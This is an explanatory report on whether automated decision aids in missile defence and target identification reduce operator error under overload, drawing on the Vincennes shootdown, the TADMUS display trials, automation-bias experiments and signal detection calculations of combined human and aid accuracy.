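# Do automated decision aids reduce human error under information overload? Evidence from missile defence and target identification

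## Information overload, decision aids and the errors at issue

An air-defence operator watches a screen that combines data from radars, radio identification signals and other units, and judges which of the objects on it are hostile. On a quiet day, the screen may show a handful of airliners. During an attack, it can show dozens of objects at once, including missiles and friendly aircraft returning home, and the operator may have minutes or only seconds to classify each one. Armed forces give these operators automated decision aids, software that filters, classifies, ranks or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. The aids are usually meant to reduce wrong decisions, but they can also lead operators into mistakes they would not have made alone. Researchers in psychology and engineering have spent decades trying to work out when aids remove more errors than they add.

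Each symbol on the screen stands for a track, the combat system's record of one detected object, with its position, speed and assigned identity. A radar echo shows where an object is and how it moves but not whose it is, so the identity has to come from other sources. One is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly transponder answers with a code. A reply is good evidence that the object is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the object may be neutral, or a friend without a working transponder (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993, *Avoiding Fratricide*).

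Another source is Link 16, the data network over which allied aircraft, ships and ground units share positions and identities. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, similarly distinguish between two kinds of support for soldiers, a query that a friendly unit answers and a continuously updated picture of where friendly units are. A weakness of a shared picture is that an operator who receives a track's identity from another unit may have no way to confirm it, much like an artillery battery firing on a spotter's report.

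Among these errors, armed forces most fear fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces. It accounted for 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 per cent, though the Office of Technology Assessment partly attributed that high share to the low total and to undercounting in earlier wars. Its review of past incidents found that in almost all of them someone deliberately fired at a target he had misidentified, and that very few came from mechanical malfunction alone. Better information at the moment of decision therefore looks like a promising remedy.

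### Where the overload comes from

Information overload occurs when more relevant data arrives than a person can process in the time available for the decision, so no fixed amount of data produces it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, write that performance holds up until workload passes a moderate level and then falls. They add that the saturation point is hard to predict because it depends on the task, the degree of automation, the tempo, and the operator's training and experience.

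The number of objects is the most obvious source of overload. In a simulation that Cummings and colleagues report, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, giving only high-level instructions. With 16 missiles, their performance and their grasp of the situation dropped markedly at both slow and fast tempos. Studies of air traffic control found a decline beyond a similar number of aircraft. However, Cummings and colleagues call the results narrow, and 16 should not be treated as a general limit.

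A single ambiguous track may also overload an operator, even on an otherwise empty screen, because one object can bring too many cues. *TEWA decision support*, a review of software for threat evaluation and weapon assignment, divides the assessment of an air target into capability and intent. Capability depends on factors such as the size and make-up of the formation, its distance from what the crew is defending, and its weapons and sensors. Intent is harder to assess because the operator has to infer it, often subjectively, from behaviour such as the target's velocity. The cues may also conflict. In the Gulf War, Iraq used the same Soviet tanks as the coalition's Syrian forces and flew some of the same French-made aircraft as the French.

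Time pressure also limits how much information operators can use. The Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, has an automatic mode in which operators have roughly 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire. Cummings and colleagues judge that too short to sort out false radar targets and check by any other means whether a target is friend or foe. Operators may therefore be overloaded by an ordinary amount of data.

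An aid that suits one of these conditions may do little for another. Software that hides irrelevant tracks reduces the number of items an operator has to consider, while software that combines cues into one assessment reduces complexity. Either can save time if the operator stops doing the work the software has taken over, although checking the software's answer uses up some of the time saved. Operators can also receive a large amount of data that doesn't include the important item. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, hundreds of alarms and warnings reached the operators in a very short period, yet no instrument showed the level of coolant in the reactor core.

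### What counts as a decision aid

The Patriot also illustrates the boundary between a decision aid and a weapon that fires by itself. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends launches and an operator must approve each one. In automatic mode, the launch goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, so the operator keeps formal authority but doing nothing amounts to consent. Without the veto, the system would no longer be a decision aid. When an operator can still approve or veto launches, how much they control the decision depends a good deal on whether they have enough time and information to disagree.

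Automation can enter at several points before that. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages, and a designer can automate each of them to a different degree. In air defence they look like this:

- Information acquisition, or gathering data: a radar sweeps the sky and detects an object without anyone pointing the antenna.
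- Information analysis: software merges several radar returns into one track and labels it a probable ballistic missile.
- Decision selection, or choosing an action: software ranks the threats and recommends which one to engage, and with which launcher.
- Action implementation, or carrying the action out: the system launches and guides the interceptor.

The decision aids discussed here operate mainly at the middle two stages. Computers now gather so much of the data that an "unaided" operator in an experiment usually has a computer but no advice on identity or action. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. How it changes the operator's task depends partly on the stage. An operator given the label "probable missile" must still decide how to respond, whereas a recommendation to fire already proposes a response.

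### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard framework for describing decisions of this kind. Radar operators of the Second World War were among its early applications: *Signal Detection Theory*, a teaching page from Hanover College, uses as its classic example an operator watching a line sweep round a circular display. Something is there or it is not, the observer answers yes or no, and the combinations give four outcomes. With "hostile" as the answer of interest, they are:

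| | Operator says "hostile" | Operator says "not hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| **Object is hostile** | Hit: the crew can engage it | Miss: an attacker may get through |
| **Object is friendly or neutral** | False alarm: the crew may fire on allies or civilians | Correct rejection: the crew holds fire |

The theory assumes that the observer places each case on a scale of evidence. Hostile tracks tend to lie higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages relative to their spread. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before saying "hostile". In *Beyond detection rate*, evidence above the criterion produces a "yes" and evidence below it a "no".

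Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Only higher sensitivity can reduce both errors at once, whether it comes from better data or from a better reading of the same data. A fall in friendly-fire incidents is therefore poor evidence on its own that an aid works, because the aid may only have made crews less willing to fire. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that sufficiently strict precautions against fratricide could increase losses to the enemy so much that total losses rose.

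Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a crew may fire, set much of the criterion in advance. The US Navy's wartime rule was to assume that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or harmless, because a single attacker that gets through can cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area assumed the opposite, because they had more layers of defence behind them and letting one intruder pass was less dangerous. The criterion also shifts without orders. In training exercises, gunners who had just come under attack were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, whether or not it was.

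Percentages of correct answers hide all this, especially when the base rate, the share of observed objects that are targets, is low. If one track in a hundred is hostile, an operator who calls every track friendly is right 99% of the time but misses every hostile one.

### Errors that involve the aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, defines two further terms for errors that an aid contributes to. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, either without checking other available information or despite information that contradicts it.

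A commission error can produce either a false alarm or a miss, so commission and omission errors do not correspond to the cells of the table above. An operator who fires at an airliner because the software labelled it a missile commits a commission error that is a false alarm. If the software wrongly labels an incoming missile as friendly and the operator accepts the label, the commission error results in a miss. An omission error occurs when the software raises no alert about the missile and the operator, who had the radar data, overlooks it.

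Automation bias means giving an aid's output more weight than its accuracy warrants instead of checking other evidence. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not, and disuse is ignoring it when one should rely on it. How much reliance is warranted depends on the alternatives. If an aid is right 99 times in 100 and the operator has no time to check, following it is sensible even on the occasion when it is wrong, so a bad outcome does not by itself show that the operator was biased. The causes of automation bias remain in dispute.

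### Three comparisons

Whether an aid "reduces human error" depends on what the aided operator is compared with. The most common comparison is with the same kind of operator working unaided. A stricter one is with the aid working alone, which shows whether the person improves on the software's performance or worsens it. Researchers can also count the errors that the aid removed separately from those it added, and the two may differ in kind.

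A person using a decision aid can do better than an unaided person but worse than the aid alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time unaided and 69 per cent with an AI system's predictions, but the AI alone scored 73 per cent. The researchers who ran that experiment repeated the design with photographs of birds. The AI again scored 73 per cent alone, but people scored 81 per cent unaided and 90 per cent with its help, so the combination did better than either the people or the AI alone.

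The hotel-review result is closer to the usual pattern. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that aided people outperformed unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract data from 420 papers. The gain over unaided people was 0.53 and the shortfall against the better performer was 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed the second comparison. The update excluded rule-based decision aids, so it is indirect evidence at best about air-defence software that works by fixed rules.

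Law, ethics or safety may require a human decision even when an operator using the aid performs worse than the aid alone. In that case, the comparison with the unaided operator determines whether to install the aid, and the comparison with the aid alone gives some idea of how much the requirement reduces accuracy.

Skitka ran an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map while steering a symbol on a screen. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid got 88 right, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always accurate. Those with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

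Aided students each made about 11 fewer errors than unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, but about six more on the other 12. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for unaided students, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Overall, they made roughly five fewer errors each. However, a student who simply obeyed the aid throughout would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events, so the aided students, even with perfect instruments, added less than one correct response in a hundred to what the aid could do alone.

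Whether an aid reduces errors overall depends on how often it is right. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe drugs with correct alerts, with incorrect alerts and with none. Across the same number of scenarios in each condition, the students made 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with incorrect ones. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts prevented 188 errors and incorrect ones added 277. At those rates, the alerts would need to be right in about 60 per cent of scenarios to prevent as many errors as they caused.

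That threshold is a rough guide and should not be applied to a missile battery. Every incorrect scenario contained both a missed prescribing error and a false alert, and the students had been told beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate. People who had often seen the system fail might have relied on it less. A simple count also gives every error the same weight, although letting a missile through and shooting down an airliner can cause vastly different amounts of harm.

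## What overload does to people: the Vincennes shootdown and the research that followed

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off, but the crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. Aegis recorded data and many of the operators' actions, so investigators could compare the crew's reports with the data the system held at the time.

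The US Department of Defense published the comparison in its *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. Aegis gathered radar and IFF data and turned it into tracks but left people to judge the type of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out when he endorsed the report.

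### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

At 0643 GMT, Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. An operator on Vincennes labelled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy".

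The ship's captain, Will Rogers, was directing a gun battle, had a helicopter in the air, and was taking command of two other ships. This work, rather than a crowded sky, overloaded him. Apart from the airliner, the main aircraft of concern was an Iranian patrol plane about 60 miles to the west. At 0650 a round jammed in one of the guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew worked. So many people were using the main voice circuit that they had trouble getting information through.

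The table compares the ship's recorded data with the crew's account, which mixes reports made at the time with later recollections. Distances are in nautical miles. Mode III is an IFF reply that both civilian and military aircraft use, while Mode II is military.

| Time (GMT) | What the system recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | Range 47 miles, Mode III code 6760 | Mode III code 6675 |
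| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | Mode II code 1100, "possible F-14" |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | 8,000 feet and descending (one operator); "possible" commercial aircraft (one officer) |
| 0652 | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, 10,000 feet at 20 miles | 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then descending |
| 0653 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 12,000 feet at 14 miles | 11,000 feet at 15 miles (one operator); 7,700 feet at 15 miles (another) |
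| 0654 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |

At 0651, Rogers's air-defence adviser told the regional commander that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Vincennes sent repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies and got no answer. Like an unanswered IFF query, the silence was weak evidence of hostility. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably not listening because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.

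Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected no radar signals to confirm that it was a fighter. He gave the order to fire at 0654:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat, and the missiles struck at a range of eight miles. In Washington, Crowe repeated the crew's version in his first public account, saying that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

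### The wrong code and the wrong altitude

The Mode II code mattered because the crew had intelligence linking code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent that code, and the ship's central computer never attached it to the airliner's track. The identification supervisor saw the code on a separate panel, which displays IFF replies from within a chosen band of distance, called a range gate. When he selected the airliner's track near Bandar Abbas, the gate was set to that area. The gate did not follow the track, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship.

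Any military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could then have produced the reply. The distance would normally make that unlikely, but the US Department of Defense inquiry found that atmospheric layers were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning. The supervisor probably read a genuine code from the wrong aircraft.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The ship's data showed a steady climb, and operators could call up the current altitude on their consoles. Yet as the aircraft closed to within 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who was giving updates over the voice circuit, began to report that it was descending. Fogarty considered that the coordinator might have read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two figures on his own console. The reported descent of 1,000 feet per mile fits either mistake quite well, because a range in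 miles misread as thousands of feet would fall at exactly that rate. The coordinator also remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles, when the system had 12,950.

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, discusses another possibility, that the crew may have received a different aircraft's altitude. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides entered it as 4131. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis automatically adopted 4131, and 4474 passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received the altitude of the American aircraft, which was descending.

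Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks, but only on the ground that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. His timeline shows that at 0652 one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots the ship later reported for the airliner. But one look by one operator does not account for repeated reports of a descent, so the reused number explains the wrong speed better than the wrong altitude.

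Some of the figures the crew remembered seem to date from after the missiles hit. One supervisor recalled 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after impact, as it fell. Such recollections are weak evidence of what the crew saw before firing.

It is also unclear how much the altitude reports influenced Rogers. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought they might have been pivotal, whereas Crowe doubted they decided the outcome. Crowe put the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. The coordinator remembered no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles, and the aircraft was still about 12 miles away five seconds before Rogers gave the order. If his memory was right, Rogers could hardly have heard of a descent before deciding, though other witnesses placed the descent earlier.

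### Stress or design

The official explanation is largely psychological. Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new data to fit it. On this account, the coordinator accepted the F-14 identification and then misperceived the altitude. The report concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

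Some of the crew's behaviour fits this account. Rogers's adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he relied on the people reporting it because, he testified, he had no reason to doubt them. One officer noticed the aircraft climbing and called out that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

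Their expectation had some basis in experience. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times; 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. But those figures cover only the aircraft that ships chose to challenge. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the region in one week that July, so airliners were far more common than the crews' experience of challenges would suggest.

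Scenario fulfilment is a weaker explanation of the altitude reports. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and unconscious distortion could explain almost any wrong report. Swapping range and altitude is a more ordinary mistake, and the layout of a display can make it more or less likely.

*Machine Failing* traces the cause to how the Pentagon acquired the software years earlier. In the "waterfall" process used for Aegis, officials fixed the requirements first, and the contractor then designed, built and tested the system in sequence. Operators could comment in detail only near the end, when changes were difficult and expensive. The article applies the same argument to the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003.

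*Machine Failing* relies mainly on Matt Jaffe for its account of Aegis. Jaffe had served on ships with forerunners of the system before joining RCA, the prime contractor, in the 1970s. He recalled arguing with his boss for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. He also said that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. *Machine Failing* also says that testing was unrealistic, partly because crews could guess roughly when and from where the simulated threats would come.

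Several findings in the Fogarty report support this view, even though it concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large shared screens, which could not display it live, and finding a way for the IFF range gate to follow the selected track. He also noted that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean, where crews have more time. The range gate is arguably better evidence for the acquisition argument than the missing indicator, because the fault would probably appear only when operators used the system near a busy airfield.

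But better software might not have prevented the shootdown. An arrow beside the altitude figure would not have helped an adviser who never looked at the figure, although one on the shared screens might have caught his eye. Rogers had also given this adviser the job of talking to headquarters by radio, on top of running air defence for the ship and the wider force. The officer in the ship's regular anti-air post was inexperienced and had not completed his qualification. New software might have eased these problems of organisation and training, but not removed them.

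The closest available comparison is USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and not in the gun battle. Its crew saw the same aircraft climbing, some operators took it for an airliner, and the captain judged that it was no threat. This suggests that workload mattered, but Sides also had different equipment, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. The design of the equipment probably contributed most to the wrong code, while workload and expectation seem to better explain why nobody corrected it. The altitude reports remain unexplained.

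Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Crowe was less sure that correct data would have changed anything, because an aircraft with no Mode II code that was approaching and not answering would still have been "assumed hostile". In signal detection terms, better evidence might not have changed the decision, because the criterion treated the aircraft as hostile until shown otherwise.

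### What unaided officers get wrong under load

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes baseline tests in which experienced officers worked through simulated missions near a coast, using existing displays that listed data but left most of the interpretation to the officers.

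The officers confused track numbers, for example recalling 7003 as 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. They attributed one track's actions to another, and some kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later. They made these errors in a simulator, so the altitude mistake on Vincennes could have happened without the fear of a real attack.

Overload can make operators less accurate or too slow. They may misjudge a track, reach the right answer too late, or never get to the track. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most of the documented errors in the baseline experiments were failures to act, such as not taking defensive measures. They call these errors of omission, although no aid had failed to raise an alert, and attribute many of them to the number of tasks. Rogers's error was one of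 accuracy. He acted in time but on a wrong identification, so an aid that only helped crews keep up would not have corrected his error.

The researchers deliberately made their scenarios demanding, so the baseline tests do not show how quickly errors increase as workload rises. The Tomahawk experiment that Cummings and colleagues reported suggests that more objects can reduce performance without extra time pressure, since performance declined even at a slow tempo. Skitka's unaided students got about 16 events in 100 wrong, which gives a rough idea of accuracy without an aid. Neither experiment involved identifying hostile aircraft.

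Additional cues may not help much either. Hutchins and colleagues cite research in which people formed only a few hypotheses from early data and struggled to add others, even when later data contradicted them. Barnett, Perrin and Walrath (1993) found similar biases in naval personnel trained and experienced in air defence. An officer who has decided that an aircraft is a fighter may therefore not reconsider after receiving more cues.

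### A display with the evidence for and against

The TADMUS researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting with him. One panel plotted a track's altitude and range over time, so that nobody had to remember earlier readings, and showed the reach of the track's likely weapons and the ship's own. Another grouped the evidence for and against a threat, with the assumptions an officer would have to make to reach either conclusion. The remaining panels summarised the selected track, compared it with typical threats, ranked tracks by urgency, and showed which planned responses were due.

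The designers wanted to support officers' decisions without automating them, and they kept the raw data available. But the prototype classed tracks as threats or non-threats and ranked them, which makes it a decision aid as this report uses the term. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a "command" display, which tells the user what to do, from a "status" display, which also gives the reasons. The prototype was mostly a status display, because officers deciding whether to fire would want to check the reasons.

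On Vincennes, the altitude plot would have shown a continuous climb. A display fed by the ship's computer would not have listed a Mode II code as evidence of a threat, because the computer had no such code, but the officers would still have heard about the code over the voice circuit.

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight teams of expert naval officers. Each team completed four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with existing displays alone and two with the prototype added, in a balanced order. The missions presented many targets in a short time, and many of the tracks were highly ambiguous. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more critical contacts early in the mission and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. They also needed fewer messages to clarify what was happening.

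Comparing each team with itself reduces the effect of differences in skill, but eight teams is a small sample. The experiment also could not show how much any one panel contributed. Officers disliked the comparison with typical threats and did not use it as intended, so the researchers dropped it from the next version.

The improvements mostly concern failures to act, which were the main errors in the baseline tests. Earlier identification is largely a gain in speed, and more defensive actions mean fewer omissions. None of the three measures covers how often a team wrongly treated harmless aircraft as hostile, which was the error the Vincennes crew made. A team could improve on all three by becoming more inclined to treat aircraft as threats, so the improvements are only indirect evidence that the display would prevent another such shootdown.

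The programme's other approach to the problem was training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes plans to study the display and team training together in the programme's last phase.

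## How the accuracy of a person and an aid combine

The Navy's tests of its prototype display could not distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to see threats. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure the two separately and to calculate the highest accuracy that a person and an aid could reach together. Real teams usually fall short of that maximum, by an amount that depends on how people weigh the aid's advice against their own judgement.

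### The best possible team

Suppose an operator and an aid each score how hostile a track looks. On both scales, harmless tracks average zero with a standard deviation of one, and hostile tracks average d′, which is h for the operator and a for the aid. The most accurate way to combine the scores is to weight each in proportion to its d′ and add them.

Take an operator with a d′ of 1.0 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0, so the weights are 1 and 2. The weighted totals for hostile and harmless tracks then differ on average by (1 × 1.0) + (2 × 2.0) = 5. If the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, the variances add, and the total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. Dividing 5 by 2.24 gives a team d′ of 2.24. The general formula is:

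team d′ = √(h² + a²)

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) use this model as their ideal and credit it partly to Sorkin and Dai (1994). When half the tracks are hostile and the criterion is neutral, the share of correct answers equals the area under a standard normal curve below d′/2. The operator alone would be right about 69 per cent of the time, the aid alone 84 per cent and the ideal team 87 per cent.

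If overload cuts the operator's d′ to 0.5, the operator's unaided accuracy falls to 60 per cent, but the ideal team's falls only to 85 per cent. The aid now adds 25 percentage points to the operator's accuracy, up from 18, while the operator adds less than one point to the aid's, down from nearly three. An aid can therefore become more valuable under overload even as the person supervising it contributes less.

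The ideal also requires the operator to know how much their own accuracy has fallen. Bartlett and McCarley describe a simpler strategy that weights both scores equally, giving a team d′ of (h + a)/√2. Under normal load, equal weighting lowers the team's accuracy by about one percentage point compared with the ideal. Under overload, it lowers the team's accuracy to 81 per cent, which is worse than the aid alone.

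| Operator's d′ | Operator alone | Aid alone | Ideal team | Equal weights | Best use of a yes/no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69% | 84% | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 84% | 85% | 81% | 84% |

The last column covers aids that show only a label, such as "hostile", and not the strength of the evidence behind it. The operator's best strategy is then to require less evidence to call a target hostile after a "hostile" label and more after a "friendly" one. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment, gives the formulas for how far to shift this criterion, which depends on how often each label is right. In the example, the best possible d′ drops from 2.24 to about 2.06, so showing only the label loses most of what the operator could have added.

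Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found that combining a person with an aid helps most when the two have similar sensitivity (d′). Two detectors with a d′ of 1.0 each can reach about 1.3 together if one passes on only a yes or a no, compared with 1.41 if it passes on its full score. Overload usually widens the gap in sensitivity between a person and an aid, which reduces the gain from combining them.

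### When the operator and the aid make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the operator and the aid err independently, but in air defence they often work from the same radar returns and IFF replies. If a friendly aircraft's transponder fails, the missing reply may bias both the operator and the software towards classifying the aircraft as hostile.

Let r be the correlation between the operator's errors and the aid's, measured separately among hostile and harmless tracks. The standard result for combining two correlated measurements is:

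team d′² = (h² + a² − 2rha) / (1 − r²)

With h at 1.0, a at 2.0 and r at 0.5, the numerator is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 and the denominator is 0.75. Team d′² is 4, so team d′ is 2.0, the same as the aid alone. The operator alone is right 69 per cent of the time but adds nothing to the team, because their score contains no information that the aid's score lacks.

The operator adds nothing to the aid's accuracy when the correlation r equals h/a. For the overloaded operator, with a d′ of 0.5, this happens at a correlation of 0.25. At higher correlations the formula gives a team d′ above 2.0 again, but only because the ideal combination subtracts the operator's score to cancel errors they share with the aid. No crew is likely to work that way, and an operator who gives their own score any positive weight would make the team less accurate than the aid alone.

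A less accurate second opinion can therefore improve a team's accuracy more than a better one, if it draws on different information. An operator with a d′ of 0.5 and an independent source, such as a visual sighting, could raise the team's d′ to 2.06. The operator with a d′ of 1.0 who rereads the aid's data, at a correlation of 0.5, leaves it at 2.0. Requiring a human check may achieve little if the human has no information beyond what the aid used.

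### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The percentages so far rest on the assumption that half the tracks are hostile. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter. These figures come from a Defense Science Board task force and are cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. For a simple calculation, each attack can be treated as one missile and each sortie as one friendly aircraft that the system has to classify once.

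An aid that detected all nine missiles and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the aircraft would produce nine true alerts and 41 false alarms. It would classify 99.9 per cent of all objects correctly, but only 18 per cent of its alerts would be genuine.

The team that was right 87 per cent of the time in the earlier example would detect only about two of the nine missiles if it used a criterion strict enough to keep its false alarms down to 41. Detecting 99 per cent of missiles at that false-alarm rate requires a d′ of about 5.4, and Bartlett and McCarley describe a d′ of 5 as near perfect performance. If a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, "missile" would be the better answer only when the evidence was more than 4,500 times as likely to arise if the object were a missile as if it were an aircraft.

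A human check on each alert could remove many of the false alarms. If an operator accepts every real missile and rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms, about four false alarms remain alongside the nine true alerts. If the operator rejects only 20 per cent, about 33 remain. The first operator spares 37 aircraft and the second spares eight, even though a person reviews every alert in both cases.

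But an operator who is quick to reject alerts will probably reject some alerts for real missiles too. The number rejected depends on the operator's own sensitivity. The figures below assume that the operator has evidence independent of the aid's.

| Operator's check | False alarms that remain, out of 41 | Missiles wrongly rejected, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 41 | 0 |
| Rejects 20% of false alarms, d′ 1.0 | 33 | 0.3 |
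| Rejects 90% of false alarms, d′ 3.0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Rejects 90% of false alarms, d′ 1.0 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Rejects 90% of false alarms, d′ 0.5 | 4 | 7.0 |

With a d′ of 3.0, the strict check lets through very few extra missiles. With a d′ of 1.0, moving from the lenient check to the strict one spares about 29 more aircraft but lets through about five more missiles. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a missed missile does less harm than shooting down five or six friendly aircraft, which depends on what the missile is carrying and where it will land. The tradeoff is even worse when the operator is overloaded.

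The calculation illustrates base rates and does not estimate the Patriot's actual error rate. One battery covers only some of the flights in a campaign, and several batteries may each classify the same aircraft more than once. Errors also tend to cluster. If an aid misclassifies one kind of aircraft on one kind of flight path as a missile, the false-alarm rate for those flights could be far above 0.1 per cent even if the overall average is low.

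### How close real teams come to the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley tested people against these ideals with a simple task. Participants saw images of blue and orange dots, split about 52 to 48, and had to say which colour was more common. An aid gave its answer before each image appeared. It had a d′ of 3 and was right 93 per cent of the time, as the instructions explained. Across three experiments, 113 people recruited from an Australian university each judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. The researchers excluded five of them for very poor unaided scores.

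Participants were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the aid, and the aid raised their d′ by an average of 0.54. However, an ideal team would have been right about 96 per cent of the time, and simply copying the aid would have given 93 per cent. The aided participants' d′ was 1.00 below the ideal and 0.29 below that of the person or the aid alone, whichever was better.

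In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, so participants could have deferred to it when the evidence was strong and relied on their own judgement when it was weak. They did no better than participants who saw only the colour label. Adding a points score in one experiment made no clear difference either. Air-defence software that displays a confidence figure may therefore bring less benefit than calculated if crews don't use the figure.

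Bartlett and McCarley think the most plausible explanation is that participants shifted their criterion toward the aid's advice, but not far enough. On the scale they used, the ideal shift was about 1.19 in either direction, and participants moved by 0.54 after one answer from the aid and 0.60 after the other. A different model, in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, fitted the data about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley found it less convincing because people would have to vary across almost the whole range from never deferring to always deferring, with no common tendency.

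On either account, many of these participants relied on the aid too little, whereas Skitka's students often relied on theirs too much. The two results are compatible because Skitka's students could have caught the aid's mistakes by checking their instruments, but in the dot task, looking harder would not have made anyone as accurate as the aid, which was right 93 per cent of the time. The same person may rely too little on an aid when their own evidence is poor and too much when good evidence is available but takes effort to check.

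The experiments also gave participants some advantages. They could look at each image for as long as they wanted, and they learned after every answer whether it was right. The computer generated the aid's evidence separately from the participants' reading of the image, so there was little reason for the two to make the same mistakes. Air-defence crews have none of these advantages, though they are trained and have far more at stake than the students, who were sorting coloured dots.

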